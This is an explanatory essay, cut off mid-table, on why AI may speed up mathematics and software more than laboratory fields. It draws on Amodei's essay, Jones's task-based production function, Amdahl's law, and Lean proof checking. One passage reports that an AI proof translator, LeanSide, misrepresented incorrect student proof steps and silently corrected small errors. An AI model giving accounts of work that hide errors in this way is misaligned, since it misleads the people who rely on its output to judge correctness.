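# Whether AI will speed up mathematics and software most, and how experiments slow discovery in other fields

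## What it would mean for one field of research to grow fastest

Scientists, engineers and mathematicians already use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as searching the literature, writing code and proving theorems. How much this speeds up a field may depend more on the field than on the AI. A mathematician needs little besides thought, while a team developing a medicine has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. This leads to the prediction that, as AI gets better at reasoning, pure mathematics and software will speed up more than the sciences that depend on laboratories, hospitals or large machines.

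Much of the discussion goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei imagined AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and considered what would still limit discovery. He wrote that people should get used to asking “how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?” *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), opens with that passage and builds a mathematical model around it. Jones thinks a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where “cognition represents nearly all tasks”, such as pure mathematics or software design. In fields where experiments make up a large share of the work, such as drug development or particle physics, he writes that progress “may accelerate modestly despite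 super-intelligence”.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects the same order for a different reason. In a conversation with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called coding and mathematics easier to automate partly because people can verify the output. A chemist with a new compound or a physicist with a prediction may have to run an experiment to check it, which takes longer. Jones looks at how much of the work is thinking, while Hassabis looks at how quickly people can check it. The two go together in mathematics but not in every field. Philosophy is nearly all thinking, yet no test settles whether a philosopher's answer is right.

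### What holds progress back once intelligence is abundant

Amodei framed the question using the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, the marginal return to hiring more pilots is low. Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way. Its marginal return is how much faster a task or field moves when more intelligence is applied to it. He considered an extreme case: millions of copies of one AI model, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed, without bodies but able to order materials and direct laboratory robots. He called this a “country of geniuses in a datacenter” and guessed at five things that would limit it.

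- The outside world moves at its own speed: cells and animals take the time they take, and many experiments have to come one after another because each builds on the last.
- Data can be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
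- People impose constraints, among them the legal requirements on clinical trials, the duty not to harm anyone and a plain unwillingness to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy that a computer must spend on each bit it erases.

Amodei expects AI to find more and more ways around these limits, even if most never disappear entirely. He treats physical laws as absolute. A limit that holds this year may loosen over ten years if, for example, AI helps design a cell culture that can replace an animal study or speeds up construction of a larger accelerator.

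Amodei is also far more hopeful about biology than one would expect from Jones's contrast. He guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. He reasons that a small number of tools and techniques, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that a shortage of ingenuity has delayed them more than the length of experiments has. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to run several times in sequence, however clever the people planning them are.

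Amodei and Jones agree that laboratories slow discovery but disagree about how much. A tenfold speed-up, though large, would still leave biology behind a field that doesn't have to wait for experiments, which is all that the claim about unequal speeds requires. Neither is reporting a measurement, since Amodei calls his figure a guess and Jones's conclusion depends on how many of a field's tasks AI can take over. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), which sets Amodei's forecast beside similar ones from other heads of AI companies, accepts the direction of these forecasts but is “cautiously ambivalent” about the size of the speed-up.

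### Research as a chain of tasks

Both arguments depend on dividing research into parts that AI can speed up and parts that it can't. Jones treats research as a set of tasks, each a step in producing new knowledge, such as choosing a question, running a trial or checking a result.

The first is the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model solved it in September 2026, using thousands of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) working in parallel for 88 hours. The second is a generic cancer drug, and Jones lists the steps involved.

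| Task | The Navier–Stokes problem | A new cancer drug |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Pick an open problem whose solution would matter | Pick a mutation that drives a cancer |
| Study it | Read earlier results and look for a line of attack | Work out the structure and function of the protein involved, using electron microscopes and mass spectrometers |
| Produce a candidate | Write a proof | Find a compound that disrupts the cancer's pathway strongly enough and with few side effects |
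| Test it | Check each step of the argument, by eye or with a computer | Try the compound on cells, then on animals, then on people |
| Pass it on | Explain, simplify and teach the result | Win approval and get the drug to patients |

The two lists have a similar structure, but their tasks differ in what they have to wait for. Nearly everything in the mathematics column is reading, reasoning or writing, while the drug column includes physical experiments, which collect new data from nature or from people. According to Amodei, cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people often years. Mistakes also take longer to recover from in drug research. When a step in a proof fails, an agent can try another at once, but when a compound turns out to be toxic in animals, chemists have lost months and must return to the lab.

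A bottleneck is a task that stays slow and so limits the whole process, however fast the other tasks become. For the drug, the bottleneck is probably the trials on people. A field that needs no laboratories may still have to wait for the results of computational experiments, which run entirely on computers but take time and computing power. For example, researchers might train a small AI model to find out whether an idea for a better one works.

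As of December 2026, AI performs some of these tasks and helps with most of the others. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. Systems called AI scientists combine several language models to review literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and analyse data, with varying amounts of human help. One of them, Carl, wrote four papers for an AI conference, and reviewers who did not know the author accepted three, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Inside Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the measured work on AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person oversees the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude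 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. Real projects are also messier than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter research tasks in practice than forecasts based on test scores imply. AI-controlled robots already run some chemistry experiments.

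In The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris lists five tasks that remain for people: deciding which questions deserve an answer, making vague ideas precise, doing experiments by hand, confirming that the evidence supports the conclusion, and picking out the work worth reading. He expects people to keep each one only until AI does it better, or until readers trust AI more than they trust other people. Physical experiments with animals look likely to stay with people longest, because automating them would take robots that he thinks are many years away.

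The other four items on Harris's list don't involve laboratories, and at least two of them, choosing questions and picking out what is worth reading, also apply to mathematics. Hassabis similarly said at Davos that coming up with a question or a theory is much harder than solving an existing conjecture. So a field without experiments can still have bottlenecks, though they are less visible.

Harris compares the present with the textile trade of the eighteenth century. Machines took over spinning in the 1760s, decades before they took over weaving, and the spinners lost their living. The hand-loom weavers prospered from cheap yarn and high demand for cloth until power looms arrived in the early 1800s. Harris thinks that pure mathematicians may fare like the spinners and biologists like the weavers, since abundant analysis would make people who can run experiments more valuable for a time.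 His forecast rests on this analogy, and he does not claim to know how long it would take (“30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks”).

### Four ways to grow

Growth in a field of research can mean more output, such as papers, proofs or code. It can also mean more solved problems, which are questions somebody had posed that now have answers. A third meaning is more useful results or understanding, which requires that other people can do something with the answer, such as teach it, build on it or treat a patient with it. A fourth is economic value, or what the improvement is worth in money. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* also allows for several ways to understand research productivity. Jones leaves the choice to whoever uses his model. His rate of progress is how fast a field improves whatever outcome it works on, and anyone who wants an economic figure puts a price on that improvement,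 such as the value of an extra year of healthy life.

Output is the easiest kind of growth to count and probably the worst guide to progress. *Could AI slow science?*, an essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reports that the number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They compare the current push for more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. Their figures predate today's chatbots, so they don't show what AI will do, but they do show that output can grow for a century without progress speeding up.

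The Navier–Stokes solution shows how the middle two meanings differ. Mathematics had an extraordinary week by the count of solved problems. But the 166-page paper that OpenAI released contains little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give with a discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is “only a tool and proxy” for conceptual understanding. After a proof, mathematicians normally spend a long time giving talks, discussing the ideas and simplifying them, ideally until a student can follow them in a textbook. Some ideas become tools that the whole population uses, decades or centuries later.

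Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind does not share the medallists' alarm. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes his reply that the standard for understanding has always moved. People wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups over decades, and it already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He wrote that it may take a village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this is not necessarily a fault. But he and the medallists agree that the work after a proof takes many people, and an 88-hour run by a company's agents does not do it for them. In September 2026, mathematics was therefore far ahead on solved problems but behind on understanding, and any economic value was further off still.

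In medicine, by contrast, a few solved problems can be worth a great deal. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 would add only one or two to a count of solved problems, but they were among the most valuable results of their decade, measured by lives saved or by money. Regulators approved them in about nine months, which Amodei cites as a sign of how fast trials can go when a treatment works very well.

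How broadly the outcome is defined also matters. Jones's examples range from narrow outcomes, such as the structure of one protein or a section of code, through a drug for a particular cancer, to very broad ones, such as human longevity or the productivity of a whole economy. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, brought a radical gain on the narrow outcome and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Jones judges that it has not by itself accelerated progress very much on the wider problem of designing drugs. Finding a protein's structure is one early step in developing a drug, and the compound that chemists design from it still has to be tested in cells, animals and people.

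## How a field's slowest tasks limit what AI can add

Jones's model is a formula for the speed of research in a field, and it covers cases like AlphaFold's. In the model, how much AI can add depends on four things: the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, how much a slow task holds up the others, and whether discoveries get harder as the field advances.

### From research tasks to a rate of progress

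Economists call a formula of this type an idea production function, because it relates the work that goes into research to the new knowledge that comes out. Let Z stand for the outcome a field works on, such as the survival time of patients with a particular cancer, and Ż for the rate of progress, the yearly improvement in Z. Jones sets

Ż = ζ × Z^φ × [ ∫ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ below 0

Here r(j) is how much of research task j the researchers and their machines complete, and the integral runs over every task in the field. The constant ζ (zeta) only sets the scale, and φ (phi) matters mostly in the longer run. The bracketed term is an average across all the tasks, and θ (theta) determines what kind of average.

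At θ = 1, the average is the arithmetic mean, in which high productivity on one task makes up for low productivity on another. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, and at θ = −1 the harmonic mean, which applies to the average speed of a journey. A driver who covers half of a 120-kilometre trip at 60 kilometres an hour spends an hour on it, so even if the other half took no time, the average could not exceed 120 kilometres an hour. Jones gave a research example in a seminar at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026). If every task in a cancer project starts with a productivity of 1 and half become infinitely productive, the harmonic average is 2. As θ falls further, the average moves closer to the productivity of the worst task.

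Other economic models represent the same idea with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of one half.

Jones assumes that people can do any task and that machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do a share γ (gamma) of them, called the automation share. He suggests estimating γ from benchmarks that break research into pieces. PaperBench, for example, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 graded tasks, and in 2025 the best AI system could do 21% of them. Anthropic's figure for the share of AI research that Claude leads is a rare attempt to measure something similar inside a working laboratory, although γ counts only tasks that a machine does in place of a person.

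A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would, so it may choose a cheap machine that is slower or clumsier than a researcher. Jones sums up how good the machines are in one index, M, which is also an average weighted towards the tasks they do worst. Mathematics benchmarks usually count every question equally, so a score of 98% looks close to perfect, but a rocket with a fault in 2% of its systems may not fly.

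The laboratory also has a fixed budget, which it divides among the tasks to make the fastest progress it can. Jones holds wages and equipment prices constant, and considers this a reasonable starting point because research and development (R&D) makes up only about 3% of the economy. When θ is −1 and the laboratory divides its budget optimally, each task's share of the budget equals its share of the total delay, so the biggest bottlenecks are the tasks the laboratory spends the most on.

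### What infinitely good AI could add

If AI improves only the tasks that machines already do, Jones finds that the percentage gain in progress from a small improvement equals the percentage gain in machine productivity multiplied by the machines' share of the budget. Labour takes about two-thirds of R&D spending in American and OECD statistics, which leaves a third for everything else, so a 1% gain in machine productivity speeds up progress by about 0.33%. This is the model's version of Amodei's marginal return to intelligence, and it shrinks as AI improves because better machines take up a smaller share of the budget. At θ = −1, machines that become ten times as productive speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and machines that become a hundred times as productive speed it up by a factor of about 2. However productive the machines become, the factor stays below 2.25.

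The multiple on progress when AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks follows from one formula:

ceiling = S^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

S is the share of today's research budget spent on tasks that AI doesn't speed up. In Jones's notation it is ρ(1 − s), where s is the machines' share of the budget and ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. At θ = −1, b is one half and the ceiling is 1/S². With s at one third, his examples give the following results.

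| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of the budget still slow | Ceiling on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All existing machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks, after AI takes over 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks, after AI takes over 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The 225-fold ceiling is optimistic because it assumes that every machine in the field, including particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive along with the AI. Jones warns that much of the third of the budget not spent on labour pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI may not replace. If AI improves only half of that third, it leaves a sixth of the total budget unimproved. The ceiling is then about 18-fold if AI takes over 90% of human tasks, and 36-fold if it takes over all of them.

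Automating more tasks can also speed up progress less than expected if the machines don't improve. Jones considers a field in which machines do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. If they then take over the remaining tasks, and do them no better than their old ones, progress speeds up 2.25 times. If the machines cost as much per result as the people they replaced, complete automation would not speed up progress at all.

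A large acceleration requires AI that is both highly capable and usable on many tasks, but breadth is the more urgent need. Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as his threshold for "transformative" AI. With θ at −1, a field can't reach that threshold until machines take over roughly half of all human research tasks, however productive the machines are. Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls steeply as their share of tasks grows, from about 100 times that of today's machines at 60% to about ten times at 80%.

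Jones and Amodei disagree about the share of research tasks AI can do. Amodei also forecasts a tenfold speed-up for biology. Jones writes that a country of geniuses in a datacenter won't deliver it if people can do no more than half of their research tasks on a computer. The geniuses Amodei describes can direct laboratory robots, so he could accept Jones's model and argue that AI's share of the tasks will go well past half. Neither has counted biology's tasks, and the model can't settle the disagreement until someone does.

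### Three invented fields, and two ceilings for each

Made-up numbers can illustrate the gap between fields. Suppose a theory field spends 5% of its budget on tasks that AI cannot speed up, a mixed field spends 50% and a trial field spends 80%, and AI becomes infinitely good at everything else.

| Field | Share that AI cannot speed up | Ceiling in Jones's model (θ = −1) | Ceiling under Amdahl's law |
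|---|---|---|---|
| Theory field | 5% | 400 times | 20 times |
| Mixed field | 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| Trial field | 80% | about 1.6 times | 1.25 times |

The last column uses a result from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program could run if only part of it benefited from extra processors. If a share r of the running time cannot be sped up and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole program runs 1/(r + (1 − r)/k) times as fast. As k grows, this approaches 1/r.

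Jones points out that Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean, so the two columns share the same θ, yet they differ by a factor of up to 20. The difference comes from whether the money saved on easy tasks is spent on hard tasks. Suppose a project in the mixed field takes ten months, five of thinking and five in the laboratory. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project takes five months and the field moves twice as fast, which is the speedup Amdahl's law gives. But the thinking also took half of the budget. If the field spends that money on a second set of technicians and equipment, and they can share the laboratory work, the remaining five months shrink to two and a half and the field moves four times as fast. Speeding up the easy tasks contributes a factor of 1/S, and buying more of the hard tasks contributes another 1/S. The cancer example from Jones's seminar gives a speedup of 2 because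 it doesn't reallocate the money.

Which column suits a field better depends on whether money can shorten its slow tasks. A chemistry group that has to test a thousand compounds can go twice as fast with twice as many robots, but money can't speed up a group that has to see how animals respond to one dose before choosing the next. Amodei points out that some experiments must follow one another, so Amdahl's law applies to part of biology. Budgets also understate waits that cost little, since a cell culture growing over a weekend uses hardly any money but still takes the weekend. In such a field the share of time is the better measure, and it could be far higher than the share of spending.

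The larger ceilings may also be too high for other reasons. Jones holds prices fixed, but if many laboratories spend their savings on the same scarce thing, such as trial patients or telescope time, its price may rise. His formula also assumes that doubling the budget doubles progress, but some of the additional work may duplicate what others are doing. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) call this the stepping-on-toes effect in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. They cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the volume of topics studied shrank by 4.63%.

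The trial field also gets close to its maximum speedup much sooner than the theory field does. If AI became ten times as productive at everything it can do, then by Jones's formula the theory field would speed up about 8 times, the mixed field 2.3 times and the trial field 1.3 times. At a hundredfold improvement, the figures are about 48, 3.3 and 1.5. By then the trial field has most of the speedup AI can give it, and further improvements in AI benefit almost only the theory field. The prediction that mathematics will speed up much more than medicine as AI improves therefore depends on a large difference in S, not on infinitely capable AI.

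### How strong the bottlenecks are

Every number so far depends on θ. If it were −½ instead of −1, the ceilings for the three fields in Jones's model would be 8,000, 8 and about 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the ceilings approach 20, 2 and 1.25. These match Amdahl's figures, but for a different reason. In this extreme case, tasks have to grow in fixed proportions, and the whole gain comes from moving money to the slow task. If the money could not move, infinitely good AI would add nothing. The order of the fields is the same across these values of θ, but the size of the lead changes enormously.

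The best direct evidence on θ is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They used a production function of the same form to estimate θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how research results varied with the inputs. According to Jones, θ was below 0 in every field, with a median of about −1.

That study estimated how teams perform when some members are stronger than others, and a θ of −1 means that the result ends up nearer to the level of the weaker ones. Jones acknowledges that these estimates come from people and argues that the same principles apply to machines. They may, but a strong researcher can correct a weak colleague's analysis, whereas no amount of analysis replaces a measurement nobody has made. This would suggest a θ below −1 for some laboratory fields. People in a team also rarely differ in productivity by a factor of a thousand,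 so applying the estimate to infinitely productive AI goes far outside the data. On the other hand, given time, researchers might reorganize their work to rely less on the slow tasks.

Jones therefore adds two tests that need no estimation. One is to ask whether a single mistake can ruin the whole project, as in software or rocketry. If so, θ is 0 or lower. The other is to look at research tasks that machines have already improved enormously and see whether progress in the field sped up just as dramatically. Statistical software takes a few seconds to run a regression on a million observations, which Jones says would take him his entire life by hand. Data analysis is a large part of what economists do, yet he sees no sharp acceleration in their understanding of the economy. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, yet astronomers still struggle with dark matter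 and biologists with many diseases.

This history includes the extreme improvements missing from the team data, but it is much less precise. Jones conceded in the seminar that it is hard to know how to measure the rate of progress in economics. The examples also can't be used to distinguish strong bottlenecks from tasks that are a small share of the work. If regressions had made up 5% of the work, a million-fold improvement would have only doubled the speed of economics, even at θ = 0. Jones would presumably reply that these tools are central to their fields, which is hard to dispute for telescopes in astronomy.

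Particle physics is another example, which Jones takes from a comment on his paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025). Computing power radically advanced some of the field's key tasks, but people still perform a high share of the important ones. Hall suggests this is because new tools can create new tasks for people, which the basic model leaves out. If cheaper computing leads physicists to attempt new kinds of analysis, the automation share may hardly rise even though machines keep taking over old tasks. That makes γ harder to forecast from a list of today's tasks.

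Bazzichi and colleagues, who study whether AI pushes firms towards radical or incremental innovations, use weaker bottlenecks than Jones. They also treat R&D as a set of tasks, but they combine the tasks with a geometric mean, which is θ = 0, so progress has no ceiling. Its speed is multiplied by the improvement in AI raised to the power of the share of tasks AI performs. In the trial field, where that share is 20%, AI that is a hundred times better makes progress 2.5 times as fast, and AI that is a million times better makes it about 16 times as fast. At θ = −1, the speedup in the trial field never exceeds 1.6 times. Bazzichi and colleagues assume their value of θ, whereas Jones's rests on some data, but the comparison shows how much the predicted speedup depends on θ.

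The ceilings also hold only while the list of slow tasks stays the same. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if tasks are automated fast enough. This is consistent with Jones, whose formulas give more weight to widening the range of automated tasks than to improving AI at a fixed set of them. As he told the seminar, every task is a bottleneck until people get really good at it, and then another task becomes the bottleneck. S can fall furthest in fields where the whole job already happens on a computer.

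A low θ also affects the people who do the slow tasks, because as AI gets cheaper and better, a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on whatever AI can't do. “Bottlenecks save labor,” Jones said at the seminar, which fits Harris's guess that people who can run experiments will gain for a time.

### Whether discoveries get harder

All of these multiples describe the moment when AI improves. Later progress depends on φ, the exponent on Z in the production function. If φ is above 0, each advance makes the next one easier, perhaps because it provides a new tool. If φ is below 0, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work.

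For outcomes that people track as a percentage growth rate, such as income per person or the density of computer chips, the dividing line for φ is 1 rather than 0. The same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total, so with φ below 1 a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth. In a hypothetical field with φ = 0, research effort rises by 2% a year, so Z also grows by 2% a year. AI then makes research four times as effective in a single, permanent step. Growth jumps to 8%, falls to about 4% after 20 years and 3.2% after 35, and eventually returns to 2%. The field ends up at four times the level it would have reached without AI. To keep growing faster than 2% a year, it would need AI to keep improving or additional money to keep coming in.

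The main evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much growth each one produces, and apply this to particular industries, products and firms. Almost everywhere they looked, research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s. Benjamin Jones reads their results for both Moore's law and the whole economy as evidence that φ is below 1, and concludes that a surge in AI capabilities will probably have larger effects at first than later on.

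Chips improved at a steady rate for decades only because companies kept adding researchers. AI could supply the equivalent of more researchers, and for a while that might matter more than any change in θ. But a one-time 18-fold increase in research effort would offset only as much further decline in research productivity as has already occurred in chip design since the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues' data come from industry, and it is unclear how well they apply to pure mathematics. Mathematicians have no equivalent of chip density, and a single theorem sometimes opens up a subject. If φ were higher in mathematics than in medicine, the gap between the two fields would be wider than the ceilings imply. If AI mostly solved the easiest open problems, a rush of results could be followed by a slower period, even though mathematics does not have to wait for laboratory work. Whether a faster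 field also speeds up the economy is a separate problem. Jones calls it a “double bottleneck” because slow industries hold back overall growth much as slow tasks hold back a field.

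## Why mathematics and programming seem to need only reasoning

In Jones's model, the largest speed-ups go to fields where almost no task has to wait for the outside world. Mathematics and programming are the usual candidates for three reasons, any one of which can apply to a field without the others. The work needs no laboratory, sample or human subject, so many copies of an AI model can do it at once. Computers can easily check many of the answers. Easy checks also let developers train models by trial and error, which makes the models better at these tasks.

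### Many copies at once

Mathematical research needs very little equipment. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) had five AI models attempt 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model worked in a software container with no internet connection. It had a text editor, some mathematical software, the source files of 476,000 papers and the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Researchers can run many more attempts by starting more containers.

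Copies of an AI can also divide up a single problem. Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that Lean can check proofs in parallel because checking one proof doesn't require the details of another. An agent can therefore assume an intermediate result and carry on while a second agent tries to prove it. If the result turns out to be false, the first agent has wasted some work. By contrast, researchers can rarely start a laboratory experiment before finishing the ones it builds on.

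Extra copies of an AI can finish a proof sooner by working on its parts at the same time, but they don't shorten the longest part, and someone still has to think of a good way to split the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof scores a proof with several parts by its longest part, since all of them have to succeed (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

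Running copies also costs money. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each attempt up to $300 and 72 hours. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. That is roughly $10,000 per solved conjecture if every attempt used its full budget, which is cheap for a result that a good journal would publish. But the returns to extra search can fall quickly. When Hubert and colleagues raised AlphaProof's search on each problem from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips, a 360-fold increase, it solved over 10 percentage points more of the problems on two hard test sets. Gaining another 15 points took a different method and up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. AlphaProof is now an old system, and newer ones may gain more from extra search. Compute is a tighter limit in AI research, because the experiments need it too.

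### How a computer checks an answer

Jones treats checking as a separate research task, which laboratories add when a single mistake could ruin a project. If people have to do the checking, it stays slow no matter how quickly the answers arrive.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

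A written proof is easier to check than to find, but it still takes experts' time. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, which needed thirty referees to grade 39 AI submissions. A proof assistant makes checking a proof much more like checking a Sudoku. A small theorem from Lean's tutorial, that “p and q” implies “q and p”, shows how. In Lean, where ∧ means “and”, it reads:

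```
example (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement: given h, a proof of “p and q”, produce a proof of “q and p”. Everything after it is the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type “whole number”. To check the proof, Lean works out its type from the inside:

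1. The statement gives h the type p ∧ q.
2. `And.right` takes a proof of an “and” statement and returns a proof of its right half, so `And.right h` has the type q.
3. In the same way, `And.left h` has the type p.
4. `And.intro` joins two proofs in the order it receives them, so the whole expression has the type q ∧ p.
5. This matches the type in the statement, and Lean accepts the proof.

If the author had put the left half first, the expression would have the type p ∧ q and Lean would report an error. None of these steps takes any insight. Longer proofs have many more of them, and people usually write short commands called tactics that generate the details. According to the Lean language reference, a small core program called the kernel then checks what the tactics produced, so a faulty tactic can't get a bad proof accepted.

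Programmers mostly rely on tests to check their code. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. A test suite, or collection of tests, might run it on the lists (3, 9, 4), (7) and (2, 2, 1) and compare the results with 9, 7 and 2. The suite finishes in a fraction of a second, and the programmer can rerun it after every change.

But suppose the function starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a bigger number. It passes all three tests, yet for the list (−5, −2) it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Each test covers only one list, whereas a proof about `largest` would cover every possible list. Wei notes that writing good tests puts the effort of checking at the start, and then anyone can quickly check any number of solutions. The tests still depend on who wrote them. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, doubts that two people would write exactly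 the same tests for one system.

### What a passed check leaves open

Lean's reference manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean checks, from the question of what the theorem means, which it doesn't. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difference with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for example, an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum somewhere. If a translator forgets to require that the set contain at least one point, the formal statement is false and can't be proved. A worse mistake is to reorder “some point x has a value at least as high as every point y” as “for every point y, some point x has a value at least as high”. The reordered statement is true of any function, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, and other people could then cite it as the real theorem.

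So a person still has to read the statement. For 18 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom used AI to write the Lean version, and Bloom reviewed each one. Reviewing a statement is far less work than refereeing a long proof, though the work grows when the statement depends on many new definitions. Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 asks about "density", which has several meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the intended meaning of the question on the website was unclear when an AI system first produced a proof.

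Lean also doesn't check the explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT found the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid Lean proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

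Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives where the Lean version needs five, and in another the two use different arguments. The theorem still holds, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, only that the Lean check doesn't show it is right. That matters if, as the Fields medallists argue, the purpose of a proof is understanding.

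When AI translates a proof into Lean, it is especially likely to hide mistakes, because an incorrect step often won't compile until it is fixed. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), which translates students' written proofs into Lean, experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, it had automatically corrected a small error.

Passing Lean's check also doesn't show that a result matters. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, writes that many of those AI has solved were obscure and could be solved with simple variations on known techniques. Others were famous, but Lean accepts both kinds in the same way, so Bloom had to pick the 68 conjectures by what he calls “a very personal and subjective judgement”.

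### Cheap checks as a training signal

Checks help in training AI models as well as in research. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes as a kind of imitation. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this “reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards” when the checker is a program, such as Lean or a test suite, rather than another model.

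AlphaProof shows the scale of training that automatic proof checking allows. Hubert and colleagues started with about a million problems in ordinary language, which a model turned into around 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, losing a point for each step to favor short proofs, and learned from whatever Lean accepted. Training used about 80,000 chip-days. Many of the translations may have been inaccurate, which would ruin a published result but didn't matter for training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a badly translated statement. With human proofs alone, it would have had only about 300,000 example steps from Lean's mathematical library.

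Wei generalizes from cases like this in his "verifier's law," which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, and mathematics and medicine differ quite sharply on them.

| Wei's property | A proof in Lean | A function with tests | A new diet |
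|---|---|---|---|
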